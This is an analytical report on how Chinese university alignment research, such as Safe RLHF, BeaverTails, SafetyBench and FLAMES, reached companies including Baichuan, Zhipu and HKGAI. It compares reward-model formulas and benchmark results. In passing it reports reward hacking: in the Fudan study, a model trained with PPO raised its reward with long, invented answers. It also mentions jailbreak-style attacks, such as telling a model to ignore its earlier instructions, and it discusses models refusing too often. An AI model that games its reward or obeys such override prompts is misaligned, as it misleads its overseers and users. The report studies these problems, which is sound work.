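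Baichuan trained the reward model only on answers from its own models, at different sizes and stages of training. Answers from open data sets and other companies' models did not make it more accurate. This fits the Peking team's results, in which scoring models trained on one model's answers worked less well on another's. It also means Baichuan had little to gain from the answers in BeaverTails, which all came from Alpaca-7B.

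Baichuan's attacks on its own model came closest to the university's practice, but the people who ran them had a different background. Yang and colleagues describe a team of ten experts in traditional internet security. The experts wrote the first safety prompts, and the company retrieved relevant passages from the pre-training data to help create the answers, producing about 1,000 examples. The experts then directed 50 outsourced workers, who attacked an early version of the chat model using six types of attack and more than 100 categories of safety values. The seven academics came from reinforcement learning, so the ten experts were very probably other people. People from the security industry therefore did at least part of the work at Baichuan that an alignment laboratory might have been expected to do.

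The company also worked on safety before fine-tuning, a stage that the Peking experiments did not cover. It filtered violent, pornographic and hateful text out of the pre-training data. It then collected several million Chinese and English pages on subjects such as law, policy and traditional virtues from hundreds of reputable websites, and showed them to the model more often than other text.

### A safety test in the style of BeaverTails

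BeaverTails inspired Baichuan's safety test, the Baichuan Harmless Evaluation Dataset. Its seven categories are discrimination, insults, illegal or unethical content, physical health, mental health, financial privacy and sensitive topics, while BeaverTails has 14 categories. Annotators wrote 1,400 prompts, a language model used these as examples to write many more, and people then cleaned the results. The final test has 70,000 prompts, 10,000 in each category. By writing new prompts, Baichuan avoided BeaverTails' non-commercial licence. The chapters on training do not mention BeaverTails.

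| Chat model | Sensitive topics | Average of all seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 13B | 87.10% | 97.50% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 78.20% | 95.45% |
| Vicuna 13B | 61.00% | 93.58% |
| ChatGLM 2 6B | 61.80% | 93.01% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 53.40% | 92.25% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 51.90% | 90.83% |
| Chinese Alpaca 2 13B | 53.20% | 89.04% |

Baichuan's 13B model beat LLaMA 2's 13B chat model by about five points on a test Baichuan built itself. More than nine-tenths of that gap comes from the "sensitive topics" category. Across the other six categories, the two models average 99.1% and 98.7%. In China, "sensitive topics" usually means politics, and Meta had no reason to train its model on what Chinese regulators consider acceptable. The result is good evidence that Baichuan trained for Chinese content rules, but weak evidence that its model was safer than LLaMA 2 in general.

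Yang and colleagues also compared the chat model before and after safety training. They report that harmlessness improved substantially and helpfulness hardly changed, but they show this in a scatter plot without giving averages.

### What the seven university authors did

The available evidence is inconclusive. The technical report does not list contributions, and its contact address belongs to the company. The strongest claim comes from the Berggruen Institute's biography of Yaodong Yang, one of the think tank's 2024–2025 fellows, which credits him with a "leadership role" in the alignment and open-source work on Baichuan 2 and two other models. Fellows usually supply such text themselves, and the biography does not explain what the role involved.

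On the available evidence, the academics may have run the reinforcement learning with ordinary methods, designed the safety test, advised the company's engineers or helped with the public release. Of these, only the safety test is visibly connected to their research. Their practical experience of RLHF could still have been more useful to Baichuan than their formula for limiting harm, though that experience would not appear in a description of the method.

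### Baichuan's later work with Peking University

Baichuan and Peking University published together again in October 2024, but with a different group from the university. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists five Peking University authors among 25, none of whom is among the seven on the earlier report. The most senior are Bin Cui and Wentao Zhang. The partners released a model under the name PKU-Baichuan-MLSystemLab, which suggests a focus on machine-learning systems rather than safety. Baichuan's engineers had already used a technique from a 2022 paper that Cui co-wrote, to save memory while training Baichuan 2. This is a clear case of a company using a published Peking University method in a model, but the method does not address harmful requests.

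The 2024 report describes a reward model with an unusual addition. Because ordinary reward models learn only from comparisons, Lin and colleagues worried that the gap between a perfect answer and a bad one might come out smaller than the gap between two bad ones, which would invite the chat model to exploit the error. They therefore asked judges to rate each answer as well as rank it, and added those ratings to the loss:

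loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) + α × [(r(w) − s(w))² + (r(l) − s(l))²]

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, r is the model's score, s is the human rating on a common scale, and α sets how much the ratings count. In an invented example, judges rate two answers 0.9 and 0.2. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.2, and another scores them 5.0 and 4.3. The ranking term is the same for both models because the two scores differ by 0.7 in each case. The second term is zero for the model that matches the ratings and about 34 times α for the other.

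Safe RLHF's cost model deals with a similar problem by using zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. The Baichuan version instead anchors a single score for each answer. Judges rated helpfulness, fluency and safety, but the formula combines them into that one score, so it cannot limit harm separately.

Baichuan also moved further from Safe RLHF in its choice of algorithm. It tested PPO against GRPO, a method that DeepSeek published in 2024 and that works without a critic model, and chose GRPO. GRPO did 3.7% better on one test of following instructions, 1.0% better on another and 0.5% worse on a third, and it saved nearly half of the training resources. Since Baichuan was dropping the critic to save training resources, it would have needed a strong reason to add two more models for harm.

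Most of Baichuan's own preference data was in Chinese, so it added open data sets in other languages. Lin and colleagues name Anthropic's hh-rlhf, Nvidia's HelpSteer2, Stanford's SHP and UltraFeedback, which a team led from Tsinghua University built. UltraFeedback is a documented example of a company using Chinese university data in alignment training, although its labels concern the quality of answers rather than harm. The list, which may not be complete, includes neither BeaverTails nor PKU-SafeRLHF.

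The 2024 report has no separate chapter on safety, and where it discusses safety, the concern is often that the model will refuse too much. Lin and colleagues found that prompts about safety easily led to excessive refusals, which annoyed users. They therefore strictly controlled the share of refusals in the training data and added rules about refusing to the system message, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

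The partners applied the training to Baichuan's internal model and to two other companies' base models, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They released the Llama version, Llama3-PBM-Nova-70B, which scored 74.5 on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. Meta's own chat version scored 46.6. The collaboration produced a working model, but ArenaHard measures only usefulness.

### HKGAI and the Pengcheng model

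The Berggruen biography also credits Yaodong Yang with leading alignment for Hong Kong's HKGAI models and for Pengcheng Naohai 33B. HKGAI, the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center, is a publicly funded laboratory rather than a company. Hong Kong's technology secretary put its research and operating costs at around HK$235 million in *LCQ7*, a written reply to a legislator in April 2025. Civil servants began testing its document assistant in mid-2024. In February 2025, HKGAI moved to a new model, HKGAI-V1, which it built by retraining all the parameters of a DeepSeek model. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) says that several universities run the centre under its leadership.

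In the technical paper *HKGAI-V1*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted Aligner, a small model from a Peking University team that rewrites another model's answers. They collected questions and answers about local values, mathematics, code and science, and asked Hong Kong annotators to correct the answers. They then trained their own corrector, HKValue-Aligner, to turn the original answers into the corrected ones. They ran it over other answers and used each original and its correction as a training pair for RLHF, with the correction as the preferred answer. HKGAI thus used its corrector to produce training data, whereas the Peking team's main experiments used Aligner to rewrite every reply to a user.

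HKGAI did not adopt Safe RLHF's cost limit. Han and colleagues discuss Safe RLHF among related research, but their training formula has a single reward and a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

| Test | HKGAI-V1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.44 | 90.80 |
| AGI-Eval (exam questions) | 88.69 | 87.64 |
| Flames (Chinese values and safety) | 68.06 | 30.12 |
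| Beaver-zh-hk (safety in Hong Kong) | 88.95 | 70.41 |

Beaver-zh-hk contains 2,508 prompts across 29 scenarios, 15 of them specific to Hong Kong. The other 14 cover general risks and seem to come from BeaverTails, which has 14 categories and a similar name. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers. HKGAI's lead on this test is large, but the laboratory had tuned its model for these local questions and DeepSeek had not. The Flames result is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues credit it to the system's ability to look up documents, so safety training may have contributed little.

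The paper is much weaker evidence about the people involved, because all four authors work at HKUST or HKGAI and none has a Peking University affiliation. Yang may still have led alignment work at the centre, perhaps on the earlier model that civil servants were using before February 2025. The public paper supports the narrower claim that HKGAI adapted one of his team's methods.

Officials have claimed much more for the model. Yau reports in *Hong Kong’s DeepSeek-powered AI tool ranks first in world for safety* that the technology secretary, Sun Dong, ranked it first in the world for safety based on an undisclosed report, so readers cannot check which models the report compared or how. The centre has since become more commercial. In *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips*, Shen describes HKGAI-V3, which is based on DeepSeek V4, and the laboratory's plans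 to sell its products and export Chinese AI. Aligner could reach paying customers through Hong Kong if those plans succeed and HKGAI still uses it.

The Pengcheng claim has the least support. Pengcheng Laboratory is a state research institute in Shenzhen, and Naohai 33B is its language model with 33 billion parameters. The biography gives no dates, co-authors or method for Yang's work on the model, so his part in it is still only self-reported. Even if the claim is accurate, Yang was a university professor helping a state laboratory, and a company would still have had to adopt the work.

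### Peking University's offer to companies

Peking University also advertises its alignment research directly to businesses. Its innovation centre in Shanghai's Lin-gang district includes an LLM Safety Alignment Center, with Yang as chief scientist. On its web page *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, the university names BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and Aligner as the research behind the centre and claims that they "lead the industry in theory". The centre targets small and medium-sized firms as well as "key enterprises" in education, healthcare and finance.

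The page names no client, product or test result. Most of the promised benefits, such as automated customer service, personalised teaching and investment advice, could come from any capable language model and have little to do with training a model to handle harmful requests. The page describes the research as strengthening "the company's leading position" without naming the company. It shows that the university wants to sell this work but gives no evidence that anyone has bought it.

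According to Yang's biography on the same page, he has raised more than 30 million yuan in research funding, partly from joint laboratories between universities and companies. Some company money has therefore reached his research, though the university does not name the companies or state how much they contributed.

### Fudan University and ByteDance

Fudan University's natural language processing group worked with ByteDance on a more basic problem, making RLHF run reliably. Zheng, Dou and colleagues published the results in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* in July 2023. Three of the 27 authors, Yuan Hua, Minghao Zhu and Haoran Huang, have a ByteDance affiliation.

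The paper explains why experience with RLHF was valuable at the time. When the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with plain PPO, its reward scores rose, which would have looked like progress to a team watching only the reward, but people and GPT-4 did not find its answers better. The model had learned to produce patterns that the reward model scored highly, including longer answers. In one Chinese example, the reward model gave a much higher score to a long, invented biography of the gymnast Zou Kai than to a short, correct one.

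Zheng and colleagues found that better warning signs were the length of the answers, how predictable the text was, and how far the model had drifted from its starting point. They also compared many small changes to PPO. Several kept training stable for a while, but only penalties that directly restrained the model's behaviour, such as the penalty for drifting, kept it stable for long. They combined the most useful changes in a version they named PPO-max.

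The work treated safety as part of general RLHF. For the English reward model, the team used 118,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's public data. For the Chinese one, it hired professional annotators, who labelled 31,000 helpfulness and 8,000 harmlessness comparisons. The team trained each reward model on both kinds of comparison, so the Fudan method, like Baichuan's, had no separate score for harm. The team released its code and both reward models, so any Chinese company could use them without hiring anyone from Fudan.

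The *Secrets of RLHF* series documents only one joint paper with ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues do not explain what the three ByteDance authors did, or whether the company used PPO-max in its own chat models. The second paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (January 2024), deals with wrong and ambiguous human comparisons in reward-model training. Its company partner was Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, which shows that the university group was willing to work with more than one company.

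## Tsinghua University and Zhipu

Baichuan and ByteDance worked with outside university teams. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, began as a university laboratory, and some people still work at both the university and the company.

### From laboratory to listed company

The Knowledge Engineering Group, led by Li Juanzi in Tsinghua's computer science department, studies data mining, language models and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Tang Jie, another Tsinghua professor, led the group's development of GLM, the design behind Zhipu's models. Zhipu spun out of the department in 2019 and turned to large language models in 2020, according to TechNode (2025). Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* also traces Zhipu to the group, and describes it as the first company in the world focused on large language models to go public, in January 2026.

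Tang and Li co-founded the company with Liu Debing, who chairs the board, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive. DIGITIMES names Tang and Liu as the effective controllers and reports that they, Li, Zhang and their allies held about 37% of the votes before the listing.

| Person | Post at Tsinghua | Role at Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Li Juanzi | Head of the Knowledge Engineering Group | Co-founder and non-executive director |
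| Tang Jie | Director of the Foundation Model Research Center | Co-founder and one of two effective controllers |
| Zhang Bo | Professor | Chief scientist |

(Yicai Global calls Tang the chief scientist, but the company's own listing documents give that title to Zhang Bo.) Li has kept both roles since the listing. The listed company, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, identified her as a non-executive director in December 2025 and still did in July 2026 (Knowledge Atlas Technology, 2026).

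Zhipu's disclosures to investors show how much of the company came from research. In 2021 it issued shares in exchange for intellectual property valued at 20.37 million yuan, a common way to move a laboratory's inventions into a spin-out. It also gave 16 full-time interns a stake in one of its employee shareholding vehicles for work that included writing code and pre-training models that handle images. Interns who do that kind of work are usually doctoral students. Zhipu says its research partnerships with universities help it find promising scientists early and recruit steadily.

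### Who wrote ChatGLM-RLHF

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zhipu trained the models behind ChatGLM, its free chat service. The company used the resulting models on its website and in its phone apps. The paper is therefore better evidence about company practice than the Peking University experiments, which used research models that nobody sold.

| Affiliation on the paper | Authors |
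|---|---|
| Both Zhipu and Tsinghua | 5 |
| Zhipu only | 2 |
| Tsinghua only | 4 |

Nine of the 11 authors were affiliated with Tsinghua and seven with Zhipu. Five had both affiliations, including Du Zhengxiao, who later appeared in Zhipu's listing documents as a core research employee. These figures understate the overlap because Tang Jie appears only under Tsinghua, although he co-founded Zhipu and was one of its largest shareholders.

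This is strong evidence that people learned RLHF in a Chinese laboratory and then used it in a Chinese product, but not that their training was purely Chinese. Of the four authors listed only under Tsinghua, Tang and Huang Minlie earned their doctorates at the university, while Dong Yuxiao and Wang Hongning earned theirs in the United States and worked there before joining Tsinghua. Dong and Wang count as returnees, and a headcount of the company's younger staff would miss them.

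The paper is much weaker evidence about transfer between separate organisations. It could count as a movement of people, a published method and a joint project, but all three would describe the same small group working in two places. Zhipu didn't have to find the methods in a journal, and its founders didn't have to persuade an unfamiliar company to adopt them, advantages that an engineer at Alibaba or ByteDance lacks.

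### Collecting preferences

The team first gathered prompts from real uses of the service and sorted them by what the user wanted, so that each kind of request had enough examples. A classifier then checked whether each prompt had a clear intention, made sense and could be answered by a model. It rejected prompts such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number.

Annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one overall, considering helpfulness and safety together. Helpfulness included accuracy, consistency and fluent language, so mixing Chinese and English for no reason counted against an answer. The guidelines defined a safe answer as one with no harmful or toxic content and nothing that might provoke controversy. The annotation guide for BeaverTails, by contrast, accepted answers on politics that gave both sides.

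Zhipu collected 221,866 comparisons of answers from various chat models, in conversations that averaged 2.4 turns. It discarded ties and cycles (where annotators preferred A to B, B to C and C to A). Baichuan had found that answers from other companies' models did not make its reward model more accurate, so the two companies made different choices about using them.

Hou and colleagues trained a single reward model on the combined preference, without the separate harm score that defines Safe RLHF. They knew of the method, since they cite Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF paper as one of several efforts to apply RLHF.

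### Correcting the reward model

Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length. The team grouped the comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each group, it balanced the cases where the longer answer won against those where it lost.

Suppose the two answers differ in length by 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a group of 1,000 comparisons, and the longer answer won 700 of them. Keeping 300 comparisons that the longer answer won and the 300 that the shorter answer won would leave a set in which length does not predict the winner. Groups with narrower ranges of length difference remove more of the bias but leave fewer examples in each.

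The reward model's scores also swung widely during training. Its ordinary loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so nothing stops both from drifting upwards together. Hou and colleagues added a term that pulls scores towards zero:

extra loss = r(w)² + r(l)²

Suppose the preferred answer scores 5.0 and the rejected one 4.3. The gap is the same as between scores of 0.35 and −0.35, so the ranking loss is the same for both pairs. The extra term is about 43.5 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, so it pulls scores towards zero. Zero has no special meaning in Zhipu's method, unlike in Safe RLHF's cost model. Baichuan's later method pulled scores towards human ratings instead.

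Scores also varied between tasks. If the reward model usually gives poems about 4 and mathematics answers about 1, a mediocre poem at 3.8 looks much better than an excellent proof at 1.9. The team therefore had a model generate a reference answer to each prompt in advance and rewarded the chat model for beating it:

training reward = r(new answer) − r(reference answer) − β × drift

Here β sets the size of the usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned version. With reference scores of 4 and 1, the poem's reward is now −0.2 and the proof's is 0.9, before the penalty. Subtracting the same number from every answer to a prompt cannot change which answer is best, so the benefit is steadier training. The reward rose similarly in runs with and without the reference. Hou and colleagues write that the run without the reference drifted less, which contradicts their argument and is probably a mistake.

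Before reinforcement learning, the team also removed prompts to which the model's answers all earned similar rewards, since they offered little to learn from. This step would probably have removed harmful requests that the model always refused in much the same way and kept those it refused only sometimes, where more training is most useful.

### Training at company scale

Training a 32-billion-parameter model with PPO took at least 8 or 16 servers, each with eight A100 chips, for two to three days. The Peking team had chosen smaller models partly because one such server was enough to train them.

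Much of the engineering concerned how to divide the work among chips. Developers can give different examples to different chips, split the calculations within each layer of the network, or place different layers on different chips. Pre-training typically combines all three methods. In PPO, however, the chat model must keep writing new answers, which takes hundreds or thousands of passes through the network and usually more than 80% of the training time. Placing layers on different chips would leave many idle during those passes, so the team used only the first two methods.

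RLHF also damaged abilities the model already had. After training, the model sometimes introduced itself as "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM, and it produced invalid JSON, a data format other software has to read. Customers would notice such faults, though university researchers studying harmlessness might never see them. To counter the damage, Hou and colleagues mixed a small number of human-written examples into each step of reinforcement learning.

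### What improved

The team compared the 32-billion-parameter model after PPO with the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. Two people judged each of 400 Chinese instructions.

| Task | RLHF model won | Tie | Supervised model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% |
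| All eight tasks | 30% | 55% | 15% |

The "15% more wins" that Hou and colleagues report is a gap in percentage points. The RLHF model won 30% of the comparisons and the other model won 15%, while more than half were ties. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test by Tsinghua researchers that uses GPT-4 as the judge, the score rose from 6.37 to 6.75 out of 10.

Length explains some of this, since the larger model's answers grew by about a quarter and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. It cannot be the full explanation, because a six-billion-parameter version scored better after PPO even though its answers became shorter. The larger reward model agreed with human judges on only 65% of test pairs, about the same as Meta reported for Llama 2's reward model, although the two companies used different test sets.

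Hou and colleagues claim that their pipeline makes ChatGLM safer, but they do not measure this. None of the eight human-judged tasks or AlignBench's eight categories concerned harmful requests. The paper documents how a company built RLHF with safety as one of its criteria.

### Huang Minlie's safety tests

Huang's Conversational AI group at Tsinghua works more directly on safety. In April 2023 it published a safety assessment of Chinese language models that covered eight kinds of everyday risk and six kinds of attack, such as telling the model to play a villain or to ignore its earlier instructions. The group also released 100,000 Chinese safety prompts, with answers from ChatGPT, for any developer to download.

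Its eight everyday risks include insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and sensitive topics. Baichuan used a very similar list of seven for its safety test later that year. Baichuan named BeaverTails as its inspiration, but its list is closer to Huang's categories than to the 14 in BeaverTails. The overlap is weak evidence of influence on a company that Tsinghua staff did not found, since any Chinese developer preparing for the same regulators might have drawn up a similar list.

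SafetyBench followed in September 2023. It has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, in Chinese and English. The format makes scoring easy and exact, but it measures whether a model can recognise the safe option. A model could choose correctly and still write a harmful answer when asked for one. The researchers found that scores on the test correlated with how safely models wrote, which partly addresses this concern.

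ShieldLM, a detector from 2024, reads a question and an answer, decides whether the answer is safe and explains why. Users can add their own rules, which matters because companies disagree about borderline cases. The Tsinghua group trained it on 14,387 labelled question-answer pairs in Chinese and English and released versions built on several Chinese companies' models, including Zhipu's ChatGLM3.

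Zhipu reported SafetyBench scores for its GLM-4 models in 2024 and for GLM-4.5 in 2025. According to the GLM-4 report, the company also removed risky examples from the training data, compared answers partly on harmlessness and had a red team look for failures. The GLM-4.5 report describes training a reward model on annotators' comparisons of answers on several criteria, including safety, much as in ChatGLM-RLHF. There is no similar record of Zhipu using ShieldLM or the 100,000 prompts.

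SafetyBench is the clearest case of work from Huang's group reaching Zhipu, but the group and the company already had ties. Tang Jie co-wrote the benchmark, as did Liu Xiao, who listed both Tsinghua and Zhipu as affiliations on ChatGLM-RLHF. Reporting a score on a benchmark is also a much smaller step than training on its data or hiring the people who wrote it.

### The purchase of Lingxin

Huang also had a start-up, Beijing Lingxin Intelligent, known for chatbots that offered emotional support or played characters. Zhipu already held about 5% of the company when it agreed, in September 2023, to buy the other 95% for 73 million yuan in cash, which valued the whole company at about 77 million yuan. Huang was one of the sellers. The buyers finished paying in October 2024.

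Zhipu's listing documents describe every seller as an independent third party, a stock-exchange term for someone without close links to the company's directors or main shareholders. ChatGLM-RLHF likewise listed Huang under Tsinghua alone seven months after the agreement. But he had sold a company to Zhipu and was writing papers with its staff, so a count based on affiliations would understate his ties to the company.

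The sale probably brought some of his former colleagues into Zhipu, along with their experience of conversations with distressed users, where a bad answer can do real harm. The price and the sellers are well documented, but there is no public record that these colleagues joined or brought that experience, and any effect on safety fine-tuning is a guess.

### The Seoul commitments and GLM-5.3

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

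Zhipu missed that deadline. The testing organisation METR counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind in 2025, and none was Chinese. In December 2025 Zhipu told investors that safety was its highest priority and cited its Seoul signature and its safety and ethics principles. Such principles state a company's values without committing it to stopping at a particular level of risk.

Zhipu showed more caution in practice when it released GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, the model launched on 14 August, and its API, which lets customers' software use the model on Zhipu's servers, opened on 19 August. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Zhipu later published the weights, the parameter files that let anyone run the model, after about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. It also reports that the licence requires some large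 firms that sell access to the model to undergo a security review by Zhipu. Concordia AI listed the staged release among the main developments in its safety brief of 10 September.

The model's hacking ability gave Zhipu a reason for the delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the company's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Zhipu achieved the improvement without a new base model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes its announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Interconnects regards post-training, which includes RLHF, as one of the company's strengths. The skills that Tsinghua's researchers brought to Zhipu therefore contribute to capability at least as much as to safety.

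Two weeks of testing can catch faults before release, but no independent party has checked Zhipu's account of that testing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found the previous model, GLM-5.2, to have mixed safeguards, and noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass them. The staged release also shows no visible influence from Tsinghua's safety groups, and managers could decide to hold back weights at a company that had never hired an alignment researcher.

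The Wire China's *Tsinghua’s Central Role in China’s AI Revolution* (2026) describes the university as a main source of the country's AI talent. Tsinghua's AI safety hub, which opened in July 2026, is too new to have influenced any of the models described here. It belongs to the College of AI, not to the department that produced Zhipu, so a student who trains there and then joins Zhipu or one of its rivals will be moving between separate organisations. This may make the transfer of research easier to trace.

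## Shanghai AI Laboratory's models, tests and staff

Shanghai AI Laboratory began as a government project, whereas Zhipu grew out of a university department. It debuted at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2020. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study by IAPS researchers, traces its funding to the Shanghai municipal government. The laboratory may also receive national funding, though only unofficial sources describe it as a national laboratory. Besides supporting industry, it aims to become a "globally renowned source" of original AI theory and technology, according to its website.

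The laboratory's leaders came from industry. Tang Xiao'ou, who founded the computer-vision company SenseTime, directed the laboratory until his death in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, a former IBM researcher, had succeeded him by mid-2024. Some staff have ties to both the laboratory and SenseTime. The IAPS researchers name Conghui He and Yu Liu as examples but did not measure the overlap. The shared staff are a channel to one company, though the IAPS researchers do not connect either man to safety training.

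In July 2024 the laboratory and the city government announced a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. The IAPS researchers speculated that the partners wanted official recognition as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. China later gave that role to CnAISDA, a network of institutions. IAPS noted in August 2025 that its study had described most of these institutions, but it did not list the network's members.

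### Tests for other developers' models

The laboratory's most widely used product is probably OpenCompass, whose code it first published in July 2023. The platform ranks language models by running them through a large set of existing tests. By late 2024, more than ten times as many GitHub users had bookmarked OpenCompass as FlagEval, a rival platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The IAPS researchers call this an imperfect measure, since people can use a platform without bookmarking it.

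OpenCompass mostly measures ability. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists six safety tests on the platform, including tests of whether a model recognises toxic comments, shows bias about race or age, repeats common misconceptions and withstands adversarial inputs. None of the tests whose content the IAPS researchers could establish measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A company could therefore use OpenCompass throughout development and learn little about its model's safety fine-tuning.

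SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark from 2024, has questions on six areas of risk, including toxic content, help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and manipulation of users. It also tests methods of attack and defence, so a developer can check whether its model still refuses harmful requests when someone tries to get round its safeguards.

Two other tests cover gaps in text-only, English-language testing. MM-SafetyBench shows that models are more likely to answer a harmful request when the user adds a related picture. Its 13 harmful scenarios come from an earlier paper that drew on OpenAI's usage policy, so they partly reflect an American company's rules. FLAMES tests Chinese-language answers for fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality. Its morality category includes traditional Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence, and its safety category penalises a model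 for claiming to have feelings or self-awareness.

HKGAI in Hong Kong also used Shanghai's FLAMES test to evaluate its HKGAI-V1 model, which far outscored DeepSeek-R1. HKGAI trained the model with a method it adapted from Peking University. HKGAI is not a company, so this is evidence of exchange between research institutions.

### One reward model with several instructions

The laboratory also trains its own language models, the InternLM family. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way to handle conflicting human preferences in RLHF. Developers often train a separate reward model for each kind of preference, but the InternLM2 team trained a single "conditional" reward model and gave it a different system prompt, or standing instruction, for each kind.

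If a user asks how to pick a lock, such a model might score a full explanation high when told to judge helpfulness and low when told to judge harmlessness. Safe RLHF would use its separate reward and cost models for these two judgments.

With the conditional design, a company does not need to train and run a second scoring model. The model may also be able to use what it has learned about language across the different kinds of judgement. But the InternLM2 team trained it with a variant of ranking loss that gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly. A ranking loss does not define a boundary between safe and unsafe answers, so a developer who wanted to set a limit on harm would have to add safety labels, as Safe RLHF does.

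### The 45-degree principle

At the 2024 World AI Conference, Zhou complained that safety technology had lagged behind capability. His "AI-45° Law" holds that on a graph of safety against capability, progress should follow the diagonal. *R²AI* (2025) expands on this, arguing that short dips below the line are tolerable, long ones raise the risk of catastrophic misalignment, and staying above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

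This last condition suits a laboratory with a mandate to support industry, because it also treats too much caution as an error. But it makes the principle hard to apply, because safety and capability have no common unit, and whether a model's progress follows a 45-degree line depends on how the axes are scaled. Doubling every safety score would make the same progress look twice as steep. The principle is a statement of priorities, and a company could endorse it without changing its training.

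Zhou also proposed a roadmap with three phases. The first, "approximate alignment", covers the safety methods that companies now use, including safety fine-tuning, RLHF and the removal of dangerous knowledge. In the second, "intervenable" phase, researchers would understand a model's internal workings well enough to act on them directly. The last phase, "reflectable AI", includes "value training" and "counterfactual reasoning", but the IAPS researchers could not tell which techniques he meant.

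### How SafeWork-R1 learned

In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory's researchers tried to improve a model's safety and capability together. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters that handles text and images, and trained it in four stages.

| Stage | What the model practised |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Long, worked reasoning, much of it from stronger models |
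| Reinforcement learning on several goals | General ability first, then safety, values and general ability together |
| "Safe-and-efficient" reinforcement learning | Shorter reasoning |
| Search | Looking up information and judging its own confidence |

In the second stage, the researchers built up the model's general ability first, then kept training it alongside safety. They had observed that a model trained to be safe tends to become less safe during later training on difficult tasks. They also chose this order partly because a more capable model better understands risky situations.

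Three "verifiers", models that score answers, supplied much of the reward. To train the safety verifier, annotators sorted answers into six classes: safe with a refusal, safe with a warning, safe without risk, unsafe, unnecessary refusal and illogical. In BeaverTails, a needless refusal counted as safe. The Shanghai researchers also added 20,000 harmless questions, with both helpful answers and refusals, to teach the verifier to tell the two apart. A values verifier judged answers as good or bad, and a knowledge verifier learned to mark down correct answers that looked like lucky guesses.

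In the second stage, the model's reward was a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task score

The task score penalises harmful answers. The researchers kept the four weights at similar sizes so that no part dominated. They set no limit on harm, so a very useful answer could in principle make up for some harm. Safe RLHF's cost limit is meant to control this trade-off.

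A limit does appear in the search stage, for a different purpose. There the researchers wanted the model to be accurate without becoming overconfident, and they updated the weight on reliability, λ, with this rule:

new λ = old λ × e^(β × (0.9 − U))

U is the model's reliability score, 0.9 is the target, and β sets how fast λ changes. With an illustrative β of 0.5, a reliability of 0.8 raises λ by about 5% per update, and a reliability of 0.95 lowers it by about 2.5%. Safe RLHF also adjusts its multiplier in proportion to the multiplier's current size. This similarity is only weak evidence that the Shanghai researchers borrowed from Peking University, because both rules use the standard Lagrangian method.

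The third stage addressed a problem particular to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers found that this thinking was often less safe than the final answer, because a model may discuss a harmful request in detail before declining it. They gave the shorter half of the answers to each general question a small bonus and the longer half a small penalty. The resulting model did better on safety and values tests than one trained without the length adjustment.

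### What SafeWork-R1 achieved

The researchers compared the finished model with the model they started from and with commercial models on four safety tests. Scores are the percentage of responses that counted as safe, except on XSTest-Safe, where they are the percentage of harmless prompts the model did not refuse.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 70.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 |
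| MSSBench | 53.8 | 74.8 | 69.1 |
| SIUO | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
| XSTest-Safe | 91.2 | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Average | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 |

In their summary, the researchers report an average improvement of 46.54% on safety tests. The average in the table rises by 25.8 percentage points, or about 41% of its starting value, so the 46.54% is presumably an average of relative gains over a wider set of tests. About half of the 25.8-point rise comes from SIUO, a test that combines harmless-looking pictures and text that together can lead to an unsafe answer. Without SIUO, the average rises from 71.8% to 88.7%.

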